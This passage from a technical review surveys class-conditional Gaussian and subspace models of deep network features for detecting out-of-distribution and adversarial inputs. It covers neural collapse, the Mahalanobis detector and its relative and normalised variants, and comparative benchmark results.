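In the limit of neural collapse, the features of each class shrink to a single point, so the density model's in-subspace variances a_kj and noise variance b_k all go to zero. A class subspace requires b_k to be small compared with the a_kj. Neural collapse doesn't determine that ratio, so it isn't strong support for the subspace picture. If the example class with a = 4 and b = 0.01 shrank tenfold in every direction, it would have a = 0.04 and b = 0.0001, and its ratio would still be 400. A class with equal variance in every direction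 could shrink by the same factor, and its variances would still be equal.

The final decision rule, which picks the class with the nearest mean in Euclidean distance, does not depend on class subspaces either. This rule is the best one when all classes are equally common and have the same spherical covariance. The simplest density in the family, with d_k = 0, would therefore fit the features of a fully collapsed network, if one added a little noise to keep the density finite.

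Trained networks usually stop well short of full collapse. If each of the ten classes collapsed to a point, the features would span at most ten dimensions, but the ResNet-18 features had a rank of 85. According to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), collapse starts before the network reaches zero training error and continues gradually afterwards. The degree of collapse also depends on the number of parameters, the training loss and the optimisation method, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) summarises. A detector has to describe the variation that remains within each class, which could take any shape.

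In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Union of 1-Dimensional Subspaces*, Zaeemzadeh, Bisagno and colleagues used PCA to plot an ordinary classifier's features for three CIFAR-10 classes in three dimensions. Each class formed a fairly round cloud, unlike the elongated class that Ndiour and colleagues found on MNIST. Neither plot can settle whether classes are round or elongated. The differences between three class means span two dimensions, so if those differences dominate the variance, the CIFAR-10 plot has only one dimension left to show the shape of the classes. A class could be strongly elongated in a direction that the plot leaves out.

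Collapse on the training images also creates a problem for fitting a density. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the test-image features of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 did not collapse in the same way. Variances estimated from training features will therefore be too small for new inputs. If the example class had variances four times as large on test images in every direction, the first two terms of the score would average 400 instead of 100, and a threshold of 124 would reject nearly every normal input.

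This resembles the bias from small samples, but more training images may not remove it, because the network has adapted to those images. Estimating the variances from images the network has never seen avoids the problem, but those images can't then be used for training. Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy and resistance to adversarial inputs improved as the collapse progressed. But *Limitations of Neural Collapse* describes several settings in which more collapse on the training data went with worse performance on test data or new tasks. More collapse therefore isn't a reliable sign of better features for a detector.

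### Training for one subspace per class

If ordinary training doesn't produce one subspace per class, a different training objective can. *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (Yu, Chan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each class lies on a low-dimensional curved set in pixel space, and trains a network to map each set onto its own flat subspace. The method, maximal coding rate reduction, aims to put the features of different classes in different, uncorrelated subspaces and to keep each subspace low-dimensional. It also aims to spread each class out within its subspace as much as possible while keeping the classes uncorrelated, which is the opposite of neural collapse.

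The objective uses the number of bits needed to store a feature vector with an error of at most about ε. Let Z be the matrix whose n columns are the feature vectors. Its coding rate is

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (p / (n ε²)) Z Zᵀ)

This is easier to read in terms of the eigenvalues λ_j of Z Zᵀ / n, which are the average squared values of the features along each principal direction, measured from the origin:

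R(Z) = ½ Σ_j log₂(1 + p λ_j / ε²)

Directions in which the features vary little compared with the allowed error add almost nothing to the rate. Spreading the same total variance over more directions raises the rate, because the logarithm grows more slowly at larger values.

The training objective is the rate for all features together minus the average rate for the separate classes:

ΔR = R(Z) − Σ_k (n_k / n) R(Z_k)

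where Z_k contains the n_k features of class k. Maximising ΔR spreads the whole set out while keeping each class compact. Without a limit on length, the network could increase ΔR simply by making every feature longer, so the method also fixes their scale, for example by giving every feature vector length 1.

A small example with two equally common classes, p = 4 and ε = 0.2 shows which arrangements the objective favours.

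| Arrangement | Rate for all features | Average rate per class | ΔR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes spread evenly over the same plane | 5.67 | 5.67 | 0 |
| Each class at one point, in opposite directions | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Each class at one point, at right angles | 5.67 | 3.33 | 2.34 |
| Each class spread evenly over its own plane, the planes perpendicular | 9.40 | 5.67 | 3.73 |

The second arrangement is neural collapse for two classes, and it scores zero. The coding rate measures features from the origin, so two opposite points lie on the same line through the origin and count as one subspace. The last arrangement scores highest, although each of its classes is more spread out than in the third.

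Yu and colleagues report that, after training on CIFAR-10, the features of each class spanned more than ten dimensions. Training can therefore produce the structure that the density model assumes. This doesn't show that networks trained in the usual way have that structure, and Yu and colleagues stress that the geometry of such networks' features is often unclear.

A Gaussian may still be the wrong density inside such a subspace. If every feature has length 1 and a class spreads evenly over all directions in its subspace, the class mean is at the origin. A Gaussian has its highest density there, but every feature is at distance 1 from the origin. If the Gaussian also has equal variance in every direction within the subspace, the score depends only on a feature's distance r from the subspace, because the feature's projection onto the subspace has squared length 1 − r².

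Yu and colleagues highlight results on clustering and on classification with wrong labels, where their features were much more robust than those from ordinary training. Neither result measures anomaly detection, so the third claim needs evidence from other methods.

### One line per class

Zaeemzadeh and colleagues built their training method for detection. They give each class a line through the origin of feature space, so d_k = 1. The network's probability for class k depends only on the angle θ_k between the feature vector and that line:

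p_k = exp(|cos θ_k|) / Σ_l exp(|cos θ_l|)

The absolute value lets a feature point either way along the line. The lines are perpendicular and fixed before training, so the network has to move the features to them. With ten classes, even a perfectly aligned feature gets a probability of only e / (e + 9), or 23%, so the loss keeps rewarding better alignment. After training on CIFAR-10, about 98% of the images had features within 2° of a class line, which leaves a residual of at most 3.5% of the feature's length.

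They argue for lines because anomalies are unlikely to fall inside a class with almost no volume. They support this with a bound on the error of telling two Gaussians apart. In a two-dimensional example, normal features and anomalies have the same mean. The anomalies have variance 1 in both directions, while the normal features have variance 1 along the line and 0.0001 across it. If both kinds are equally common, the best classifier errs at most about 7% of the time, and this bound approaches zero as the normal features' variance across the line does.

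This argument assumes that the features of anomalies stay fixed while those of the normal class shrink towards a line. In practice, the same network computes both, so training that pulls the features of normal images towards a line may pull those of unfamiliar images towards it too. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether lines help detect anomalies.

Zaeemzadeh and colleagues tested their method with cropped and shrunken TinyImageNet and LSUN images as anomalies. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, they reported an AUROC between 98.1% and 99.4%, compared with 91.0% to 94.5% when an ordinary network's highest class probability was used as the score. With CIFAR-100, the AUROC was between 88.6% and 95.7%, compared with 72.2% to 82.0%. The method needs no anomalies for tuning.

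But the full method does more than place features on lines. It measures the angle between a new feature and the leading direction of each class's training features. It also repeats the measurement with 50 slightly different versions of the network, drawn at random from a distribution over its weights, and records how often the angle to the nearest class falls below a threshold. A test that switched these parts on and off, with CIFAR-10 as normal data and reduced TinyImageNet images as anomalies, gave these AUROC values:

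| Training | One network | 50 sampled networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| One line per class | 95.6% | 96.8% |
| One line per class, all perpendicular | 95.9% | 98.5% |

The highest class probability of an ordinary network scored 91.0% on the same pair of datasets, so most of the improvement without sampling came from measuring angles in an ordinary feature space. Even a nearly perfect union of perpendicular lines added only 0.7 points to the detection score with one network and 2.2 points with sampling, and it lowered classification accuracy from 96.0% to 95.4%.

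Zaeemzadeh and colleagues also compared their method with a detector that fits Gaussians with a tied covariance to ordinary features. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged inputs that are correct with the share of targets found, and is 1 for a perfect detector. On the four CIFAR-10 tests, the Gaussian detector scored 0.969 to 0.985 and their line-based method scored 0.930 to 0.962. The comparison is uneven because the Gaussian detector was tuned using some anomalies, but it shows that a detector can do very well without using one subspace per class.

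The method did much worse on videos of human actions, where the anomalies were actions missing from the training data. Its AUROC was 75.7% on one collection, compared with 66.0% for the highest class probability, and 61.9% on another, compared with 59.7%. These anomalies resemble the normal data far more than scene photographs resemble the objects in CIFAR-10.

### Training for round clusters

Another group of methods trains the features to follow a Gaussian mixture with one component per class. Wan and colleagues start from the fact that ordinary classification losses reward only a high posterior probability, which a feature can have even when it is far from every class mean. Their loss therefore has two parts,

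L = −log P(k | x) − λ log f_k(x)

where k is the correct class, x is the feature vector and λ sets the weight of the second part. The first part rewards correct classification, and the second pulls each feature towards a region where its own class has high density. An optional margin multiplies the distance to the correct mean by 1 + α during training, so a feature must be clearly nearer to its own mean than to any other.

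The mixture has no class subspaces. Wan and colleagues restrict each covariance matrix to be diagonal to avoid numerical problems, and they use the identity matrix in their detection test. With the identity matrix, d_k = 0 and the noise variance is the same for every class, so the score reduces to the distance from the nearest mean.

That test used adversarial versions of all 10,000 MNIST test images. Wan and colleagues report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses the same share of anomalies as it wrongly flags among normal inputs. It was 3.1% with the Gaussian-mixture loss and 37.7% with an ordinary softmax loss. But for the softmax network they used the classifier's largest score rather than a distance, so the comparison changes both the features and the detector. The centre loss, which adds to ordinary training a term that pulls features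 towards their class mean, is a closer comparison because it was also tested with distance as the score. Its equal error rate was 10.2%.

In *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2020) later changed the second part of the loss. They wanted to maximise the density of the full mixture, but the network could do that trivially by collapsing all features to the origin or by scaling them up without limit. They therefore used a simpler lower bound, which penalises the squared distance from each feature to every class mean. They show that, under some approximations, the best solution puts all class means at equal distances from one another. Neural collapse has the same symmetry, but with a different loss.

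Their detection results on CIFAR-10 look very strong, with an AUROC between 98.6% and 99.3% for four kinds of attack, compared with 60.2% to 85.4% for features from ordinary training. Both ranges come from the same detector, a kernel density estimate, which adds up small bumps centred on training features. The results therefore show that the loss produces features that make attacks easier to detect, but they don't test the class Gaussians as a density model.

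These results also apply only to attackers who don't know about the detector. When the attack was designed to fool both the classifier and the detector, the AUROC fell to 84.3%, and 70.1% of attempts fooled both. With ordinary features, the AUROC was 53.8% and every attempt succeeded.

Training features to lie near lines and training them with Gaussian-mixture losses both improved detection in these tests, although the first produces needle-shaped clusters and the second produces ball-shaped ones. Both methods put normal features close to a known, simple set, which may matter more than whether that set is a subspace.

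### Do dimension estimates work on features?

Researchers have often applied nearest-neighbour estimators, such as those in the last section, to each layer of a network. Most found that the estimated dimension rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that these estimates don't track the true dimension. If they are right, the fall isn't evidence that networks compress their data onto low-dimensional sets.

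Their proof uses the fact that most layers are Lipschitz, meaning that a layer never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than some fixed factor L. Suppose the data have dimension d near a given input, in the sense that the probability of finding a data point within a small distance r of it shrinks like r^d. The layer maps everything within r of the input to within Lr of the output. The region around the output therefore contains at least as much probability, so its probability can't shrink faster than r^d, and the dimension there is at most d. Since this holds at every layer, the true dimension can never rise through the network.

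The estimates do rise, so they must be wrong. A constant bias can't explain the rise, because it would leave the order of the layers unchanged. The argument also applies to each manifold in a union of manifolds. To check this case, Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension for individual ImageNet classes in a ResNet-34, a deeper version of the ResNet-18, and those estimates also rose in the early layers.

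However, true dimension is defined at infinitely small distances, while a detector works at the scale of its data. A strip 10 units long and 0.01 wide has dimension 2, but if its points are about 0.1 apart, an estimator will return a value near 1. If a layer stretches the strip's width a thousandfold, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to about 2. The true dimension is still 2, but the higher estimate reflects a real increase in how much the data vary across the strip's width.

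Experiments by Schulte and Rügamer fit this interpretation. They ran 10,000 text prompts through three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and took the feature vector at the last position of each prompt. The estimates closely followed the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is low when a few directions hold most of the variance and high when many share it. For example, the entropy is zero for a single direction and log 10 for ten directions with equal shares. Schulte and Rügamer report the same close match for several image networks, including vision transformers.

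Neither the number of units nor the average angle between feature vectors can explain the pattern in the language models, because every layer had 4,096 units and the average angle hardly changed from layer to layer. In the early layers, the distances to the nearest neighbours and to more remote ones grew by similar amounts, so their ratios moved towards 1, and a ratio near 1 gives a high estimate.

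These findings weaken one argument for low-dimensional features but don't affect the evidence from ranks and eigenvalues. A subspace density depends on how variance is distributed over linear directions, which the eigenvalues measure directly. A falling dimension estimate in the last layers can still suggest that variance is concentrating in fewer directions, but it doesn't show whether those directions differ by class.

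Schulte and Rügamer also show that a language model's representations have dimension zero. A model has a finite vocabulary and assigns each word or word fragment one point in its first layer, so these points form a finite set. The same holds for the later layers if the prompts have finite length. Any finite set has dimension zero, whether its points lie on a line or are spread throughout a ball, so the result doesn't count against an approximate subspace, even though it seems to rule out manifold structure. Schulte and Rügamer mention that Robinson and colleagues raised separate concerns about the manifold hypothesis for language-model embeddings in 2025.

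The case for class subspaces is weaker still in networks that learn from images without labels. DINO, one family of such networks, now produces feature vectors with up to 4,096 numbers, and Schulte and Rügamer show that common estimators of dimension give values far below the true one when the true dimension is that high. Neural collapse gives no reason to expect compact classes in these networks, because it describes training with class labels. A user who adds labels afterwards would have to check on held-out images whether a few directions hold most of each class's variance and whether those directions differ between classes.

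## How well do class-conditional Gaussian models of features detect unfamiliar inputs?

The best-known detector of this kind fits one Gaussian per class to the features of a trained network. It doesn't use class subspaces, and it gives every class the same covariance matrix. Most later detectors in this family either relax that restriction or correct for the errors it causes.

### The 2018 detector

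Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, start from a trained classifier and leave its weights unchanged. They run the training images through it, collect the feature vectors from the layer just before the class scores, and compute the mean μ_k of each class. They then subtract from each vector its own class mean and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences. The confidence score for a new feature vector x is

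M(x) = max_k −(x − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_k)

which is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.

Sharing one covariance matrix across classes allows every training image to be used in estimating it. In a layer with 512 units, a covariance matrix has 131,328 free parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images for estimating a shared matrix, but only 5,000 per class for estimating ten separate ones.

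Lee and colleagues add two refinements. One is to change every pixel of the input by a small fixed amount, in whichever direction raises M(x), and then score the changed image. This separates normal inputs from anomalies better but requires extra passes through the network.

The method also uses several layers. At each one, it reduces every feature map (the grid of activations that one filter produces) to its average, fits new means and a new shared covariance, and computes a score M_ℓ. The final score is a weighted sum of the M_ℓ, with weights from a logistic regression on examples of normal and anomalous inputs. In a DenseNet (a common type of image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10, earlier layers often detected LSUN and TinyImageNet images better than the last layer did.

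### The argument from linear discriminant analysis

Lee and colleagues justify their model with the argument from the last section that Gaussians with a tied covariance lead to a softmax. The quadratic term in the log density, −½ xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x, is then the same for every class and cancels in the posterior probability, which leaves

P(k | x) = exp(w_k · x + c_k) / Σ_l exp(w_l · x + c_l)

with w_k = Σ⁻¹ μ_k and c_k = −½ μ_kᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_k + log π_k. Lee and colleagues infer, cautiously, that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" class-conditional Gaussians.

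But other distributions lead to a softmax too. If the density of class k is proportional to h(x) exp(w_k · x), where h is any positive function shared by all classes, then h cancels and the posterior is a softmax. Examples include Gaussians with a shared covariance and vectors of zeros and ones whose coordinates are independent within each class. Training a softmax classifier fits only the posterior, so it does not determine h. A detector needs h, however, because h largely determines how quickly the density falls away from the classes.

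Lee and colleagues also support the model with experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, where choosing the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the softmax classifier. This shows that the fitted means and covariance reproduce the boundaries between classes well, but the comparison does not test the density far from all classes, where a detector has to work.

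### What the detector achieved

Lee and colleagues measured how much each refinement helped, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and treating house numbers from SVHN as anomalies. They compared their scores with the highest class probability and with ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues. ODIN divides the class scores by a constant before the softmax and changes the input slightly to raise the highest resulting probability.

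| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 96.7% | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| With changed inputs | 98.3% | 7.7% |
| With several layers | 98.4% | 8.6% |
| With both | 99.1% | 3.6% |

The Gaussian model alone detected anomalies better than the class probability did but considerably worse than ODIN, so the two refinements account for much of the method's reputation. With both refinements, it had a higher AUROC than ODIN on every pair of datasets in the study. The gap was largest for networks trained on CIFAR-100. For one such network, a ResNet tested with LSUN scenes as anomalies, FPR95 was 9.1%, compared with 54.4% for ODIN.

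These figures come from detectors tuned on 1,000 normal images and 1,000 images from the same source as the test anomalies. A user who doesn't know what anomalies to expect can't do this. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with detectors tuned on adversarial images instead of real anomalies. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, most results changed little. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, FPR95 rose from 9.1% to 43.4% on LSUN and from 8.1% to 58.1% on SVHN.

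Lee and colleagues write that their method, tuned without real anomalies, outperforms ODIN tuned with them. This holds for most pairs of datasets, but on CIFAR-100 against SVHN with the ResNet, their method's AUROC was 84.4% and ODIN's was 93.9%.

The results were the best of their time, and the detector did well against standard adversarial attacks that weren't designed to evade it. But the unfamiliar test images were house numbers and shrunken scene photographs, which look very different from the objects in CIFAR. Most users now simplify the method by using only the last layer's features, which removes the need to tune layer weights. *ReMaD*, a 2026 paper on adapting detectors to new settings, describes the method in this form. *TrustMix* (2026) still finds that intermediate layers help in deeper networks, and averages the distances over blocks of layers.

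### Do separate covariances or mixtures help?

Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, tested the assumption that all classes share a covariance. They trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and plotted its two outputs. The two classes formed clusters of clearly different shapes, even though the network ended in a softmax. They also pointed out that the argument from linear discriminant analysis could apply only to the layer that feeds the softmax, whereas Lee and colleagues had also used the model in earlier layers.

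They then fitted three models to the same features: Gaussians with a tied covariance, Gaussians with a separate covariance for each class, and a Gaussian mixture for each class. They used BIC to choose the number of mixture components. To make the larger models feasible, they averaged neighbouring activations in very large layers and used PCA to keep 99.5% of the variance. This sometimes removed 90% of the dimensions.

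The table gives the AUROC at the last three layers of a small network for MNIST, and after the last three blocks of a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet for CIFAR-10. Each cell lists the scores of the tied, separate and mixture models, in that order. The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the classifier's loss.

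| Normal data and anomalies | Nearest the output | Next | Furthest in |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 92.1 / 91.8 / 92.9 | 75.3 / 93.5 / 92.9 | 89.0 / 97.5 / 97.0 |
| MNIST, handwritten letters | 91.9 / 93.2 / 94.0 | 93.4 / 96.3 / 96.2 | 93.1 / 97.2 / 96.7 |
| MNIST, one-step attack | 84.4 / 85.9 / 87.2 | 66.8 / 85.7 / 88.6 | 62.6 / 92.0 / 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet), SVHN | 90.0 / 93.1 / 94.2 | 92.3 / 94.3 / 94.3 | 92.3 / 94.3 / 94.2 |
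| CIFAR-10 (ResNet), LSUN | 79.8 / 80.8 / 78.2 | 84.3 / 82.9 / 75.3 | 84.3 / 82.9 / 75.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet), one-step attack | 87.9 / 89.0 / 91.0 | 91.8 / 91.9 / 92.5 | 91.8 / 91.9 / 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (DenseNet), SVHN | 77.2 / 75.2 / 76.7 | 73.3 / 84.7 / 85.2 | 51.1 / 78.1 / 78.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (DenseNet), LSUN | 64.8 / 69.9 / 69.5 | 95.4 / 95.2 / 94.8 | 74.8 / 78.2 / 78.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (DenseNet), one-step attack | 83.6 / 86.4 / 85.7 | 90.3 / 92.5 / 92.7 | 80.5 / 88.0 / 88.0 |

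Separate covariances improved the AUROC by an average of 1.5 points in the layer nearest the output, 6.0 points in the next layer and 9.0 points in the innermost layer. This fits the argument that the tied model is a reasonable approximation only near the softmax. But two of the nine tests, with gains of 27.0 and 29.4 points, account for much of the innermost layer's average, and the median gain there was 4.1 points.

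The tied model alone had the best score in four of the 27 cells. It never beat separate covariances by more than 2 points, but on LSUN it beat the mixture by about 9 points in both inner layers of the ResNet. Those two layers have almost identical scores throughout, so they are hardly independent evidence. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that mixtures have too many parameters for the available data. In the innermost DenseNet layer, the mixture and the single Gaussian have the same scores, probably because BIC selected one component.

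The choice of layer mattered at least as much as the choice of model. On LSUN, the tied model's AUROC was 64.8% in one DenseNet layer and 95.4% in the next. No layer was best for every kind of anomaly, so a user without examples of the anomalies can't reliably choose one.

Ahuja and colleagues' results also show why high classification accuracy is weak evidence that a density model fits the features well. In the innermost layer of the MNIST network, the mixture classified 86.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 98.3% for the tied model. Yet the mixture was better at detecting Fashion-MNIST, with an AUROC of 97.0% compared with 89.0%.

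On the one-step attack, the larger models beat the tied one in every comparison, though by only 0.1 to 3.1 points on the ResNet. Ahuja and colleagues also tried an attack that adds a four-pixel border to every frame of a video, which lowers an action classifier's accuracy from 84.1% to 4.2%. In the last layer, the model with separate covariances had an AUROC of 99.4%, compared with 83.2% for the tied model. The classifier's confidence had an AUROC of 12.0%, far below chance, because the network was more confident about attacked videos than genuine ones. The attacks in these tests targeted only the classifier, not the detector.

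This is moderate evidence for the union-of-subspaces picture, because it suggests that the shape of the feature distribution differs by class, at least in the inner layers. It doesn't show that each class has a few high-variance directions with spherical noise around them, because Ahuja and colleagues removed the lowest-variance directions for all classes together and then fitted full covariance matrices.

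### Anomalies that resemble the normal data

A detector that can tell house numbers from animals may fail on an unfamiliar animal. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. Researchers call anomalies "far" when their content and style both differ from those of the normal data, and "near" when both are similar. A standard test for near anomalies uses CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, or the reverse.

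Ren and colleagues split the Mahalanobis distance into one term per eigenvector of the shared covariance matrix. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, CIFAR-10 images had clearly larger terms than normal images along the 120 directions with the largest variance. The terms along the remaining directions were about the same for both, so they don't help separate the two datasets, and their random variation hides the difference in the first 120 terms.

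The relative Mahalanobis distance removes most of this variation. It needs one more Gaussian, fitted to all the training features without labels, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. If D_k(x) is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class k and D₀(x) the squared distance under the unlabelled Gaussian, the new score is

min_k D_k(x) − D₀(x)

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, up to a factor and a constant. It measures how much worse the best class fits the input than a general model of the training data does.

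The subtraction works because Σ₀ equals the shared within-class covariance plus the covariance of the class means. The two Gaussians are the same along any direction where all class means coincide, so their terms cancel. Along directions where the means are far apart, the variance in Σ₀ is much larger than the within-class variance, so the subtracted term is much less sensitive to a given deviation.

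Suppose the features have 500 directions, the class means differ widely along 100 of them, and an anomaly adds 40 to the distance along those 100. The plain distance has a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32, so the AUROC is about 81% if anomalies vary as much as normal inputs. The subtraction removes the variation from the other 400 directions but adds some along the 100, so the standard deviation falls to about 20 and the AUROC rises to about 92%.

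In experiments with networks trained from scratch, Ren and colleagues found these AUROC values:

| Normal data and anomalies | Plain distance | Relative distance | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Genomics benchmark | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |

The plain distance did worse than the class probability in all three tests, and on the genomics data it was little better than chance. The relative distance did best of the three scores, though it beat the class probability by less than a point on the image data.

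The genomics result also depended on how long the network was trained. The plain distance had an AUROC of 66.2% after 50,000 steps but only 53.1% after 500,000, even though the network had become a more accurate classifier. The relative distance improved along with the classifier and then levelled off.

The relative distance loses most of its advantage over the plain distance in some large networks that were trained first on a broad dataset and then on the normal data. Ren and colleagues tested a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Before the second stage of training, the relative distance raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 67.2% to 79.9%. After that stage, the plain distance had the higher AUROC, 94.4% compared with 93.1%. On a language benchmark, where the anomalies are requests outside the categories the system knows, the relative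 distance was 16.5 points better before the second stage and 0.3 points worse after it.

Ren and colleagues suggest that the second stage removes the directions that don't separate the classes. The scores may also be high because a broad training set already contains images much like the supposed anomalies. In the genomics test, the relative distance was still 16 points better after the second stage.

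### Features of uneven length

By 2025, the Mahalanobis distance had a reputation for being excellent with some networks and poor with others. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) gives an example with ImageNet as the normal data and NINCO, a hand-checked set of images from other classes, as the anomalies. The FPR95 was 31.3% with one vision transformer and 58.2% with a SwinV2, a more recent transformer, although the SwinV2 classified ImageNet more accurately.

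They traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. In high dimensions, Gaussian vectors from one class should have nearly the same length. For example, with 1,024 independent coordinates of mean zero and equal variance, the standard deviation of the squared length is only about 4% of its average. The SwinV2's feature vectors have 1,024 coordinates, but their lengths varied far more than expected under the fitted Gaussians, both within and between classes. In the transformer that worked well, the lengths were roughly as expected.

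A shared covariance is inaccurate when the feature vectors of different classes have different lengths. Suppose two classes are equally common. The features of the first have length 100 and a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 directions, and those of the second have length 200 and a standard deviation of 2. The shared variance is 2.5, which is too large for the first class and too small for the second. An anomaly near the first class must therefore deviate much further before the detector flags it. Dividing every feature vector by its length gives both classes a standard deviation of about 0.01.

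Müller and Hein found that in the SwinV2, distance increased with the length of the feature vector, whether or not the image was normal. Images of a single colour often produce weak activations and therefore short vectors, which explains why the detector accepted some obvious anomalies.

One remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. For the SwinV2, this change reduced a measure of how far the class variances deviate from the shared ones from 0.26 to 0.12. It stayed at 0.05 for the transformer that already worked well.

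Normalising feature vectors to the same length also fits the picture of class subspaces. Changing only a feature vector's length moves it along a line through the origin, and for each class this line points roughly towards the class mean. Variation in length therefore gives each class its own direction of high variance, which a tied covariance can't represent. Normalising removes this variation and makes the classes' covariances more alike.

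Müller and Hein tested the change on 44 public ImageNet models and averaged the FPR95 over five sets of anomalies.

| Score | Mean FPR95 over 44 models |
|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 52.7% |
| Distance to near neighbours among the training features | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% |
| ViM (residual from one common subspace, combined with class scores) | 41.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 41.8% |
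| Relative Mahalanobis distance, normalised | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, normalised | 34.9% |

Normalising lowered the FPR95 of the plain distance by 7.6 points on average and helped in 41 of the 44 models. The FPR95 of one ResNet-50, trained with a contrastive loss, fell from 95.5% to 44.5%, but the average reduction would still be about 6.6 points without that model. The three exceptions were an ordinary ResNet-50 and two vision transformers whose feature lengths were already even, and their FPR95 rose by between 2.5 and 2.9 points. On NINCO alone, the average reduction was 10.9 points.

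The normalised distance was the best of the tested scores for 30 of the 44 models. It also fixed the plain distance's obvious failures on artificial images, such as noise. Across three different networks, the plain distance had an FPR95 of at least 10% on 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 kinds of artificial image tested. The normalised distance kept it below 10% on all 17 kinds for all three networks.

The remaining errors depend strongly on the type of anomaly. With the SwinV2, the normalised distance accepted only 1.6% of the plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist, but 62.0% of the images in SSB-hard. A score based only on the class scores accepted 47.8% of the latter. The improved density was therefore not the best choice for every shift, which can't be seen from an average over several datasets.

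On CIFAR-100, normalising lowered the mean FPR95 over eight networks from 52.5% to 44.1%. Transformers pretrained on a broad dataset reached 19%, but an ordinary ResNet-18 still accepted 73% of the anomalies.

### Where these scores rank now

Claims that one detector is best usually rest on its inventors' own tests. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compares 22 scores, including the plain and normalised Mahalanobis distances but not the relative one. Its two main types of network are VGG-13, an older convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer pretrained on a broad dataset. The normal data are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet.

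The anomalies were grouped into near, middle and far by their distance from the normal data in the feature space of CLIP, a separate network trained on images and captions. The main measure was the error that remains among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds. The top group reported for each setting contains the scores whose performance was statistically indistinguishable from the best.

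| Anomalies | Scores often in the top group, VGG-13 | Scores often in the top group, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Scores computed from the class scores | No consistent winner; the normalised Mahalanobis distance is among several |
| Middle | Angle to a class prototype, distance to the decision boundary | Reconstruction error after kernel PCA |
| Far | The same two, and a score guided by nearest neighbours | Residual from a subspace, ViM, and a score based on normalised likelihood |

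Normalising improved the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, but the normalised distance rarely reached a top group on these small datasets. The plain distance reached one for far anomalies on VGG-13, under one unusual training method that lets the classifier decline to answer. Projecting the features onto the leading principal components of the whole training set also improved the plain distance on VGG-13, but not enough to reach a top group.

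The order changed on ImageNet, where the normalised distance was the best score in 34% of cases across 47 models, more often than any other score, and the plain distance was best in 6%. This agrees with Müller and Hein, but the two findings are not fully independent because both studies draw on the same public library of models.

The two studies seem to disagree about small datasets, because the normalised distance came first on CIFAR-100 in Müller and Hein's study. They differ partly because Müller and Hein's main CIFAR-100 comparison leaves out several scores that did well in the later study, such as the angle to a class prototype and the reconstruction errors. The networks and measures also differ. Absence from a top group is also weaker evidence than membership, because Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not adjust their main tests for the large number of comparisons. With that adjustment,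 the top groups kept all their members but could gain new ones.

The paper relates the rankings to neural collapse. In VGG-13, the classifier's weights lined up closely with the class means, and scores based on prototypes and boundaries did well. In the transformers, the alignment was much weaker, and scores that measure the distance from a subspace did better. This is a correlation, as the paper acknowledges, because the experiments did not vary the degree of collapse while holding everything else fixed.

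In a 2026 revision of their paper, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a later benchmark by Krumpl and colleagues. The benchmark tested 21 detectors on eight sets of anomalies, using 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways. No detector was best for every network, so the choice of score depends on how a network was trained as well as on its architecture.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to choose a score without using any anomalies. They trained a simple model on the VGG-13 networks to predict from eight measures of neural collapse which scores would do well, then applied it to ResNet-18 networks. The best score on the predicted shortlist closed 55% to 80% of the gap between the single best fixed score and the ideal choice. But a shortlist contained about eight of the 22 scores, so a user would still have to choose among them. For ImageNet models and vision transformers,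 a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

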